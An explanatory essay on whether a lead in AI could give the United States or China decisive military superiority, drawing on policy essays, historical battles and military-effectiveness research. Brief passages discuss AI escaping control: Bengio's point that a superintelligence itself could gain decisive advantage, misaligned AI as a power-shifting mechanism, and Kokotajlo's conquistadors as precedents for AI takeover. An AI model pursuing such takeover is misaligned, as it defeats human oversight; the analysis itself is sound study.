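# Advanced AI and Military Power: Whether an AI Lead Could Give One State Decisive Superiority

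## The claim and the steps it depends on

Governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and security scholars disagree about whether a lead in AI could give one state military superiority over every other. The most ambitious view is that a state whose AI is a few years ahead could defeat its rivals with little loss to itself and then keep them from ever catching up. A more ordinary view is that AI is an important military advantage that rivals can copy or counter, as they have with others. Nearly everyone who writes on the question has the United States and China in mind.

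Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, set out the ambitious view in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He pictured AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses running in data centres. Its government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence collection and analysis, and general science, and still have half the population left. He wrote that a nation with such AI facing one without it, or even one three years behind, could be like "an army of World War II Marines facing an army of medieval swordsmen".

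Taken literally, the comparison equates a three-year lag in AI with some five centuries of military change. Amodei gives no calculation behind the three years. He also makes the claim conditional on how capable AI will soon be, and says only that this "could" happen. Perhaps he meant only to convey how one-sided the fighting would be. That is still a very strong claim about two industrial states, since swordsmen have no useful way to fight against machine guns.

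### Earlier versions of the idea

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine would obtain one. Such an advantage could lead to what Bostrom calls a "singleton". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The advantage produces a singleton only if its holder uses it and the result lasts.

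Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the concept to the United States and China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He writes that this advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", because the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

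Aschenbrenner's numbers are far smaller than Amodei's. If a lead of one to three years produces a gap of 20 to 30 years, each year of lead is worth between 7 and 30 years of military change. Amodei's comparison with swordsmen, read literally, implies at least five times the top of that range. So a reader could accept everything Aschenbrenner says about the pace of weapons research and still think it doesn't support Amodei's comparison.

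### The terms

An *AI lead* is how far one state's best AI is ahead of a rival's, stated in months or as a difference in measured capability. *Lag* is the time the trailing state needs to reach what the leader can do today. The two measures are easy to confuse. Suppose some score for AI capability doubles every *d* months, and the trailing state follows the leader's path *L* months late. At any moment the leader's score is then

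2^(*L*/*d*)

times the follower's. With a doubling time of six months (a round number, for illustration), a lag of six months means a factor of 2 and a lag of three years means a factor of 64. This is one reason why three years can sound like an age to people who build AI. The formula says nothing about armies, though. No agreed exchange rate exists between a score on an AI test and military power.

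*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that required systems able to stand in for human minds in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". OpenAI's 2018 charter instead requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that a system could meet while still being of little use to an infantry company under electronic jamming.

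*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models, mostly supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. It limits how many of the AI "geniuses" Amodei describes a state could run at once, which is why so much of the policy argument concerns chips.

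*Decisive strategic advantage* here means enough superiority for one state to impose its will on all its rivals. Some writers call the military part "decisive military advantage."

Some of the disagreement comes from people talking about different systems. Aschenbrenner makes his claim about superintelligence, while many of his critics discuss AGI, a system about as good as a capable person. Someone could consistently think that superintelligence would overturn the military balance and that AGI would not.

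### Five steps from a lead to lasting control

Amadori and colleagues call the ambitious view the "dominance doctrine" and present it as an argument in stages. These stages can be divided slightly further, into five steps.

1. A lead exists, in something that matters for war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei, points out that one country can be ahead on the hardest mathematics problems while another has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. For him what counts is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other.

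2. The lead lasts or grows. The usual argument is that AI will take over AI research itself. Progress then depends on how good a state's AI already is, so whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Theft is the obvious counterweight, and Aschenbrenner himself expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories greatly improve their security.

3. The lead yields usable weapons. Proponents list drone swarms, cyber weapons, missile defences and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Somebody also has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to where the fighting is.

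4. The weapons defeat a rival that can retaliate. Against a nuclear power the leader must destroy or block nearly all of the other side's nuclear forces, because a few surviving warheads could cost it several cities.

5. Victory yields lasting control. The winner has to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and go on stopping them. It also has to hold together at home, and Amadori and colleagues note that this is far from clear.

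All five steps also depend on the state controlling its own AI. Amadori and colleagues treat this as the assumption that separates people who expect domination by a state from people who expect human extinction. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, writes that either the people who control a superintelligence or the superintelligence itself could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard criticizes Amodei for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese state.

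The strong claim, that an AI lead would give one state lasting dominance over armed rivals, depends on all five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). At 50 per cent a step, the figure is about 3 per cent. Such estimates can be too low if the later probabilities don't reflect the earlier steps. For example, if a lead did grow without limit, good weapons would be much more likely to follow. The calculation also omits shortcuts, such as a rival giving way without a war because it believes it would lose.

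A weaker claim, that AI could give a state an important but ordinary military advantage, depends on far fewer steps. The state must have a lead, keep it long enough to put something into service, and get weapons or better decisions out of it. It need not disarm a nuclear power or rule anyone afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, makes roughly this claim. It suggests that AGI, once militaries adopt it at scale, could upset existing balances, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search, or between precise weapons and numerous ones. Those changes would be large and could favour either side.

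A claim of middling strength is that an AI lead might let a state win a conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons, but would not give it the power to coerce a nuclear-armed one. Most evidence about AI-guided drones or AI-assisted hacking bears on the weak or the middling claim, and supports the strong claim only through the third step.

The weaker claim is enough to justify a good deal of policy. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, and that it needs drones and cyber defences to match. But he rejects the inference that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else.

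### The case against automatic dominance

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, directly challenges the strong claim. In it, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without taking a position on whether or when it will arrive, and asks what the United States or China could do with it. He argues that success in building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the state would still have to turn a technical capability into wealth, power and influence. For that, AGI must be able to do specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with other ways of doing them. Stokes thinks the conversion may sometimes fail.

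He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- Economic growth and productive capacity. A richer state that can build more has more to spend on everything, including arms. RAND has a related concept, "decisive economic advantage", for the case in which an early lead in AGI becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance and does not fade like an ordinary head start.
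- Influence over the global information environment. If people in many countries get their news and answers through one state's AI systems, that state gains some hold over what they believe.
- New military capabilities. This is the mechanism at the centre of Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's arguments. Stokes's examples include offensive cyber tools, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a hostile news article on his report.
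- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control. Misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend. A state that built AGI first could be the first to suffer from it.
- Downstream political effects. AGI could unsettle the society that adopts it, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion its effects before social cohesion deteriorates.

Only one of the five is military, and a state could lose power as well as gain it through the last two. Stokes also divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The strong claim depends heavily on the third phase. If that phase is short, the leader has little time to build and use new forces. Stokes adds that the phases may blur, because AGI might not arrive at a definite moment or in a way that outsiders can observe.

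Defenders of the strong claim can reasonably reply that turning technology into power is mostly skilled work, which the geniuses would supply. Amodei assigns 10 million of them to drone manufacture for this purpose. The disagreement is then about how much of the delay comes from thinking and how much from mines, factories, field tests and training. Amodei himself concedes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", a remark that *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents as a reminder of physical bottlenecks.

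The reply gives less support to the fifth step. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, grants that AGI might produce "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy. But it argues that powerful states would still face limits on using military capability to get the political results they want, and that the new weapons might make some of those limits worse.

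Neither side is reporting measurements. Stokes describes his method as informed speculation, drawing on the history of US–China competition. He advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it. This advice suggests he thinks AGI could bring more than a modest advantage, but he disputes that it would do so "automatically".

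### Who holds which view, and what they stand to gain

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and the passage about the swordsmen leads to a request for wider controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The company also promises to put substantial money behind its own legislative proposals. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Amodei himself wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI companies praising their technology can come across as propagandists, and he warned against "talking your book".

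Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain by commercial interest alone. The June essay asks for mandatory testing of his own industry's models and for a government power to block their release. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities, coordinated in a way that he says would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. His view of the military stakes had not softened. Bauschard quotes him as writing that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies" if they kept control of their AI. This time he did not qualify the claim with "could", and he gave no figure for how large the lead would have to be.

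Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he too profits if investors come to share his expectations. Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain that position. Some people with no products to sell also believe in the danger. Yoshua Bengio, an academic computer scientist, treats decisive strategic advantage as something to prevent.

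The think tanks have their own interests. RAND lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, among the donors to its work on the geopolitics of AGI, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. According to CNAS, Stokes served in the White House on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president. Think tanks of this kind also depend on being useful to officials. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, uses that closeness to Washington to present the report as a preview of American policy, but Beijing has an obvious interest in discrediting efforts to contain its technology.

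The two American camps are also more connected than their conclusions suggest. Amodei thanks Richard Fontaine and Jason Matheny for comments on drafts of the June essay. Matheny has led RAND and Fontaine has led CNAS. In 2025, Fontaine also joined the trust that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission.

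## What large technology gaps did on past battlefields

Amodei's example of swordsmen fighting Marines is hypothetical, but armies with very unequal weapons have fought many times. The better-armed side routed its opponent in such well-known cases as Cajamarca in 1532, the First Opium War of 1839–42, Omdurman in 1898 and the Gulf War of 1991. But at Isandlwana in 1879 and Adwa in 1896, the side that had better weapons, or at least expected to, lost badly.

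The last column of this table roughly measures the technology gap by how long before the fighting the better-armed side, or its neighbours, had last relied on weapons like its opponent's. Most of the figures for the colonial wars are estimates.

| Fighting | Better-armed side | Opponent | Deaths (better-armed side / opponent) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 Spaniards | 3,000–8,000 attendants and guards, with a large army nearby | 0–5 / about 2,000 | over 2,000 years |
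| First Opium War, 1839–42 | about 4,000 British and Indian troops in 1840, over 10,000 by 1842 | about 800,000 Qing troops on paper, across the whole empire | probably under 100 in battle / thousands | about 150 years |
| Omdurman, 1898 | about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | about 50,000 Sudanese Mahdists | about 50 / over 10,000 | about 10 years for rifles, nearly 200 for spears |
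| Gulf War, 1991 | 795,000 Coalition troops | hundreds of thousands of Iraqis | 240 / probably tens of thousands | 12 to 30 years |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | about 1,700 British and colonial troops | about 20,000 Zulus | about 1,300 / at least 1,000 | nearly 200 years for spears |
| Adwa, 1896 | about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops | about 100,000 Ethiopians | about 6,000 / several thousand | 10 years or less |

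The number of years separating two sides' technology does not reliably predict the result. The Coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had one of the smallest gaps in the table and lost about one soldier in 3,300. The victors at Omdurman lost about one in 500, and the better-armed side at Isandlwana lost three in four.

### Pizarro and Cortés

At Cajamarca, Francisco Pizarro had 168 men, 62 horses, four cannon and 12 early handguns, according to the Wikipedia article *Battle of Cajamarca*. His men hid around the town square, invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, seized him and killed his mostly unarmed retinue. Atahualpa's army, which World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* puts at 80,000, was nearby but didn't intervene. Pizarro won that day by surprise and by holding a hostage, so it is poor evidence about the effect of better weapons.

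The fighting that followed is a better test. At Jauja in 1533, Spanish horsemen overwhelmed Atahualpa's supporters. EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* explains that men with clubs and slings could do little in open country against horses, steel swords and body armour. A horseman could outrun his opponents, strike down at them and survive most of what they threw. Armies in the Near East had iron weapons and cavalry by the ninth century BC, which is where the figure of over 2,000 years comes from. But the Spanish advantage depended on terrain. When the Incas rebelled a few years later, they destroyed several Spanish columns in the mountains, where horses were of little use.

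Pizarro also had luck and help. Smallpox had spread south ahead of the Spaniards and killed the previous emperor. Two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* says Pizarro exploited local alliances, disease and the civil war as well as superior technology. Lakeman (2025) points out in *Conquest of the Incas* that even with reinforcements, the Spaniards rarely had more than 500 men in one place, in an empire of perhaps 10 million.

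Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, drew a lesson about AI from these conquests in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering people who thought an AI would need technology that outmatched the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' technology was better, but not by a huge margin. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He infers that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had done this sort of thing before.

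His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who secured a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. No epidemic or civil war helped him, though he did find local allies.

Readers of the essay objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo has a fair answer for Mexico: smallpox arrived after Cortés had already held and lost the capital, it also struck his native allies, and the final siege was a hard fight against a large army. He adds that an empire with 90 per cent fewer people would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. One critic replied that a society that loses that many people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90 per cent. The critic seems to be right about Peru, where the epidemic killed the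 ruler and set off a war of succession that had just ended when Pizarro arrived.

Kokotajlo may also underrate the equipment. At his talk on the essay, a questioner suggested that armour Aztec weapons couldn't pierce was a kind of godlike power. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that they came close to annihilation several times. He now describes conquest as mainly a diplomatic process, in which winning a battle attracts allies who help to win the next one.

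According to Kokotajlo, natives made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, so most of the fighting was between people with similar weapons. A modest advantage can decide such a war if it tips an existing balance of power inside the enemy's territory. The precedent may therefore apply less well to a war between the United States and China, where it is hard to see who would play the part of Cortés's allies.

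### Steamers, rifles and machine guns

In the First Opium War, Britain's main advantage was mobility. Qing soldiers had matchlock muskets, which European armies had given up by about 1700, and heavy guns in fixed forts. The British had shallow-draught steamers, including the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, that could tow sailing warships up a river against wind and current. The fleet could attack a fort from the side its guns did not cover and land troops behind it. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal that supplied Beijing with grain crosses the Yangtze. The Qing government made peace the following month.

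The Qing army was enormous, but the government had scattered it in garrisons across the empire, and reinforcements on foot took weeks or months to reach a threatened port. The British could choose where to strike next. They also wanted only money, trading ports and Hong Kong. They did not try to disarm or govern China, and their force was too small to have done so.

At Omdurman, Herbert Kitchener's army had the advantage in range and rate of fire over the Mahdists, followers of the religious movement that ruled Sudan. His army stood with its back to the Nile, supported by gunboats, and its artillery opened fire at well over a mile. Maxim guns, each firing about 500 rounds a minute, and magazine rifles then stopped nearly everyone who came closer. The Mahdists also had thousands of rifles, but these were mostly older single-shot models, and many of their men carried spears or swords.

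Their commander, the Khalifa Abdullahi, made the result worse by attacking in daylight across open ground. On Kitchener's side, the 21st Lancers gave up their technological advantage when they charged what looked like a thin line of men and rode into a crowded dry riverbed, where they fought at arm's length with lances and swords. They lost 21 dead in a couple of minutes, over two-fifths of the whole army's dead for the day.

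At Isandlwana, the British made the same mistake on a larger scale. Their infantry had the Martini-Henry, a breech-loading rifle accurate at several hundred yards, while most of the Zulus had spears, clubs and old muskets. But Lord Chelmsford had marched away that morning with about half his force to look for the enemy, leaving the rest in an unfortified camp. The main Zulu army had moved to within a few miles undetected, and the defenders met it in a long, thin line that the Zulus could go around. Once the fighting was hand to hand, the British lost the advantage of their rifles' range.

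That afternoon and night, some 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus attacked the British post at Rorke's Drift, about ten miles away. The defenders, around 150 men, had the same rifle and the same technological advantage as the British force in the earlier battle, but were more heavily outnumbered. They held the post from behind a barricade of mealie bags and biscuit boxes, and 17 of them died.

Adwa is a less clear case of the better-armed side losing, because most of the Ethiopian soldiers had weapons comparable to the Italians'. Emperor Menelik II had bought modern rifles and some artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. The Italian commander sent his brigades forward at night with a bad map. They drifted miles apart, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one after another. An army with roughly equal weapons and five times as many men ought to win, but Italy's leaders wrongly assumed that a European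 army would have a decisive advantage.

### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

The Gulf War is the most important case for the argument about AI because both armies had tanks, aircraft, radar and missiles. Aschenbrenner relies on it for his claim about a 20-to-30-year lead. *The Victor* (Jamieson, 2015) records that the air campaign began on 17 January 1991 and lasted less than six weeks, and that the ground campaign took four days. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the difference in technology "utterly and completely decisive" and counts 292 Coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 Coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

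He writes that the Coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, but it clearly outnumbered them in the theatre, according to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), which puts Coalition deaths at 240 out of 795,000 troops. His death count and Biddle's probably differ in which deaths they include. The technology gap was also uneven. Iraq's best tank, the Soviet T-72, entered service about 12 years before the American M1A1.

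Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist who studies military affairs, tried to explain why the Coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a rout. Specialists had tried hard to predict the losses, but even the best published estimate was too high by a factor of three, and most were more than ten times too high. Their failure is a reason for caution when experts say confidently that a new technology will or won't change the outcome of a war.

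Biddle shows that, contrary to the usual explanation, Coalition technology had not destroyed the Iraqi army or its will to fight before the ground troops arrived. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard, which had lost less than a quarter of its tanks, fought back. In the Battle of 73 Easting, an American troop with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Iraqi fire destroyed only one American vehicle in the whole battle.

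Better tanks don't fully explain this either. The US Marines attacked with M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights and advanced armour of the M1A1, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, American units with M1A1s had fought hundreds of mock battles against a highly practised opposing force with simulated T-72s, and had almost always lost.

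Biddle concludes that new technology and Iraqi mistakes together produced the result. The Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles did not stop tank rounds, and on a flat desert they made each position visible from thousands of metres away. Iraqi outposts gave no warning of the American advance. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack began.

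Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army tested the idea by recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a computer simulation and changing one or two conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi errors | American conditions | American vehicles lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
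| No warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
| Exposed positions | Thermal sights and air supremacy | about 2 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and air supremacy | almost 50 |
| Exposed positions | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| Both | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| Both | Neither advantage | 40 |
| Both | Both advantages, but a strung-out attack | over 25 |

With both errors corrected, American losses rise from 2 vehicles to almost 50, and Iraqi losses fall from 86 to about 30. This is because the Americans lose the benefit of their thermal sights, which let them see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis in the sandstorm that day. If the Iraqi tanks stay below ground level until their own crews see a target, the Americans have nothing to shoot at from a distance.

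Biddle argues that better technology makes an army's mistakes more damaging. It therefore widens the difference between skilled and unskilled armies, but changes much less in a war between two skilled ones. *Military Power* (2004) develops this into a theory of twentieth-century land warfare. In this theory, armies can survive weapons that would destroy them in the open if they use the "modern system" of cover, concealment, dispersion, and close cooperation between infantry, armour and artillery. Biddle compared the Gulf War with the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through with little technological advantage, and with Operation Goodwood, a British attack in 1944 that failed despite overwhelming material superiority.

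A less reassuring reading of the simulation is that a defender has to be nearly perfect against a sufficiently advanced attacker, and few real armies are. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulated Iraqis had American levels of skill in everything except the two errors, poor positions and missing warnings. They still lost 86 vehicles and destroyed only two, and correcting just one of the errors barely helped. If AI widened the technology gap well beyond that of 1991, a defender might need more skill than any army could achieve.

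Daryl Press, another political scientist, objected that either the Coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own to produce a rout. He cited the Burqan oil field, where Marines with old equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi Al Batin, where he said Iraqi tanks got close enough to hit the M1A1 but their shells failed to penetrate it. Biddle replied that Burqan shows little, because repelling a weak attack is much easier than assaulting prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, the Iraqis shot very badly, with at least 76 T-72s scoring between 4 and 11 hits at point-blank range, but they still destroyed four M1A1s.

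Biddle's argument about those two battles is more convincing. But he also says that Press is answering a different question. Press asks why the war was one-sided, while Biddle asks why Coalition losses were extraordinarily low. Press's question matters more to a state that fears conquest, because the Coalition would still have taken Kuwait if it had lost ten times as many soldiers.

Biddle's result is also difficult to apply to AI because he treats technology and skill as separate things. They were separate in 1991, when nobody could buy a machine that would tell a brigade commander to dig in or notice that an outpost had stopped reporting. AI that plans, trains and checks for mistakes would change skill as well as weapons, and could do so for either side. The leader's army might rarely commit errors, but even AI a few years old might rid the laggard's army of the elementary mistakes on which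 a rout depends.

### What the statistics show

The six cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how often the side with better technology wins. In *Military Power*, Biddle also looked at twentieth-century wars more generally. The size of a state's economy, population or armed forces predicted the winner little better than a coin toss, and knowing which side had newer tanks and aircraft did not help much either. The test of weapons covers few wars because usable data on both sides' equipment are scarce.

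Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, got a different result by measuring wealth per person. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010), he examined battles fought between 1898 and 1987 and judged each army by the casualties it inflicted relative to those it suffered. The more economically developed side consistently fought better. Earlier studies had attributed military effectiveness to democracy, education or culture, but most of these effects disappeared once Beckley accounted for income.

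He later proposed, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), a simple index of a country's power:

GDP × GDP per person

The second factor, income per person, stands in for how efficiently a country uses its resources. A state with twice its rival's GDP but a fifth of its income per person gets 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, times the rival's score. This fits the First Opium War, which China lost despite having a much larger economy than Britain. Beckley found that the index predicted the winners of wars and disputes over two centuries better than GDP alone or the standard index of national capabilities.

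The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Biddle's economic measures are mostly of size, which is a bad predictor. Rich countries tend to have better weapons, but also better-educated soldiers, more training and working supply systems. Beckley's measure combines all of these advantages, so it doesn't show how much comes from technology. His finding still gives some support to the view that AI will produce power through the economy, provided that the growth arrives before the war.

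### The historians' dispute over European conquest

Historians debate the same question over a much longer period. Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) makes the classic case for technology's role in nineteenth-century European conquest. Steamships carried Europeans up the rivers of Asia and Africa, quinine kept them alive in malarial regions, and breech-loading rifles and machine guns won the battles. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) mentions Headrick's steamships and quinine among its precedents for AI. It also quotes Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, who says that AI's military impact will depend mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

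Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), extends the case for technology back to the centuries before industry. He argues that gunpowder weapons suited conquest at a distance because a small force with ships, cannon and forts could hold out against a large one. In a Caltech interview, *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, he rejects disease as a general explanation, since people in India had the same immunities as Europeans. The Chinese had invented gunpowder weapons, and armies across Asia used them expertly. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman argues that Europeans still took the lead because their rulers were in a winner-take-all tournament.

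The model works roughly as follows. Two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to take part, then chooses an amount of military effort *z* at a cost of *c* per unit, and wins with a probability equal to his share of the total effort. When each makes his best choice given the other's, total effort is

*P* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

and the first ruler gains by fighting only if

*P* × (*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂))² > *b*.

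Rulers therefore spend heavily on war when the prize is valuable and mobilisation is easy. A ruler who finds mobilisation much harder than his rival does is better off staying out, so sustained fighting requires fairly well-matched rivals. Western Europe had such rivals for centuries, and they improved their guns by using them. In Hoffman's account, technology is thus only the immediate cause. According to an H-France review of his book, he considers gunpowder insufficient by itself and treats Europe's political history as the underlying cause.

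Jason Sharman, a scholar of international relations at Cambridge, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over the great Asian powers before the Industrial Revolution. The massed musketeers and large armies that supposedly made Europe strong almost never left Europe, and the expeditions sent overseas were tiny. His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes early European expansion to local allies and, above all, to European deference to powerful Asian and African states. On this view, the Portuguese kept their ports partly because the large land empires didn't much care who held them.

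Sharman and Headrick mostly write about different centuries and could both be right. Hoffman and Sharman disagree, and Sharman seems stronger on Asia before about 1750, when Europeans held coasts and islands but rarely defeated a major land power. He is less convincing on the period after that. The East India Company's conquest of Mysore in the 1790s owed a good deal to British command of the sea, which Mysore's rulers had tried and failed to challenge by building a navy. By then the Company also had more revenue than any other power in India. All three would probably agree about 1842, when Britain, with the help of steamships, defeated China, the largest empire in Asia.

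### Routs between industrial powers

These cases show at most that a technology gap of a few decades can be enough when the better-armed side is also more skilled, and that a far wider gap may not save a careless army. The army routed in 1991 made elementary mistakes, and an army with a much wider technological lead lost at Isandlwana. The cases therefore don't establish a threshold, such as 150 years for a small force to beat a huge empire or 12 to 30 years for a larger force to beat a regional army.

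None of the losers was an industrial power of the same size as the winner. When such powers have fought each other, routs have been rare, and technology has not been the main cause of those that occurred. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 with tanks that were on average no better than the French ones, but it used them better. By Biddle's comparison, Germany still lost soldiers at more than twenty times the rate of the Coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.

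Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 comes closer to a technological rout. Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle, adopted some 25 years earlier, that let them fire several times as fast as the Austrians and reload lying down. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, roughly half of them prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000. But the Austrians had better artillery, and four years later the Prussians beat a French army whose rifle was clearly superior to theirs. When comparable powers have fought, the side that led in one kind of weapon has tended to lag in another.

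A technology gap of only three years contributed to one very lopsided battle. In the Philippine Sea in June 1944, American carrier pilots and gunners destroyed about 300 Japanese aircraft in a day, while the Americans lost about 30. The main American fighter had entered combat in 1943, three years after the Japanese Zero. The Americans also had radar to direct their fighters, far better-trained pilots, more ships, and an economy several times as large as Japan's. Forcing Japan to surrender still took another 14 months, a blockade, the burning of most large Japanese cities, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war.

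No two industrial powers of similar size have ever fought with a gap of even 30 years in every kind of weapon. History therefore offers little direct evidence about how a war would go if AI opened such a gap.

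## How long past technology leads lasted and what they achieved politically

Industrial powers seldom fall decades behind a rival in every kind of weapon, because they copy its new weapons or find ways to counter them. Copying or countering a weapon has taken anywhere from three years to more than thirty. Some states won surprisingly few concessions from their rivals even while they were ahead.

### How rivals catch up

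A state that is behind can catch up by buying a technology, copying it, stealing the plans or inventing it independently. The Soviet Union did all four in the decade from 1944. Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East that year, and a Soviet copy flew in 1947. Britain sold the Soviet Union jet engines in 1946. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which outperformed most Western fighters when it appeared over Korea in 1950. Spies supplied a design for the atomic bomb, and Soviet physicists worked out a hydrogen bomb largely on their own.

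A rival can also develop a countermeasure, such as a missile that shoots down the leader's aircraft. The missile cancels the leader's advantage without giving the rival the ability to bomb anyone, but that may be enough for a state that mainly wants to avoid conquest.

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the "advantage of backwardness" has shrunk because weapons have become so complex. Scholars of international relations used to assume that latecomers had this advantage because they could skip the cost of research, avoid the leader's mistakes and spend what they saved on improvements. The number of components in a combat aircraft rose from hundreds in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with the others,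 so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

Copying advanced military technology is difficult because the imitator needs what economists call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test ranges, precise machine tools and people who have built something similar before. In the early twentieth century a car factory could supply most of this, and Rolls-Royce was making good aircraft engines within a year of starting. Civilian industry is now much less help. Soviet spies obtained the method for making the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to use it.

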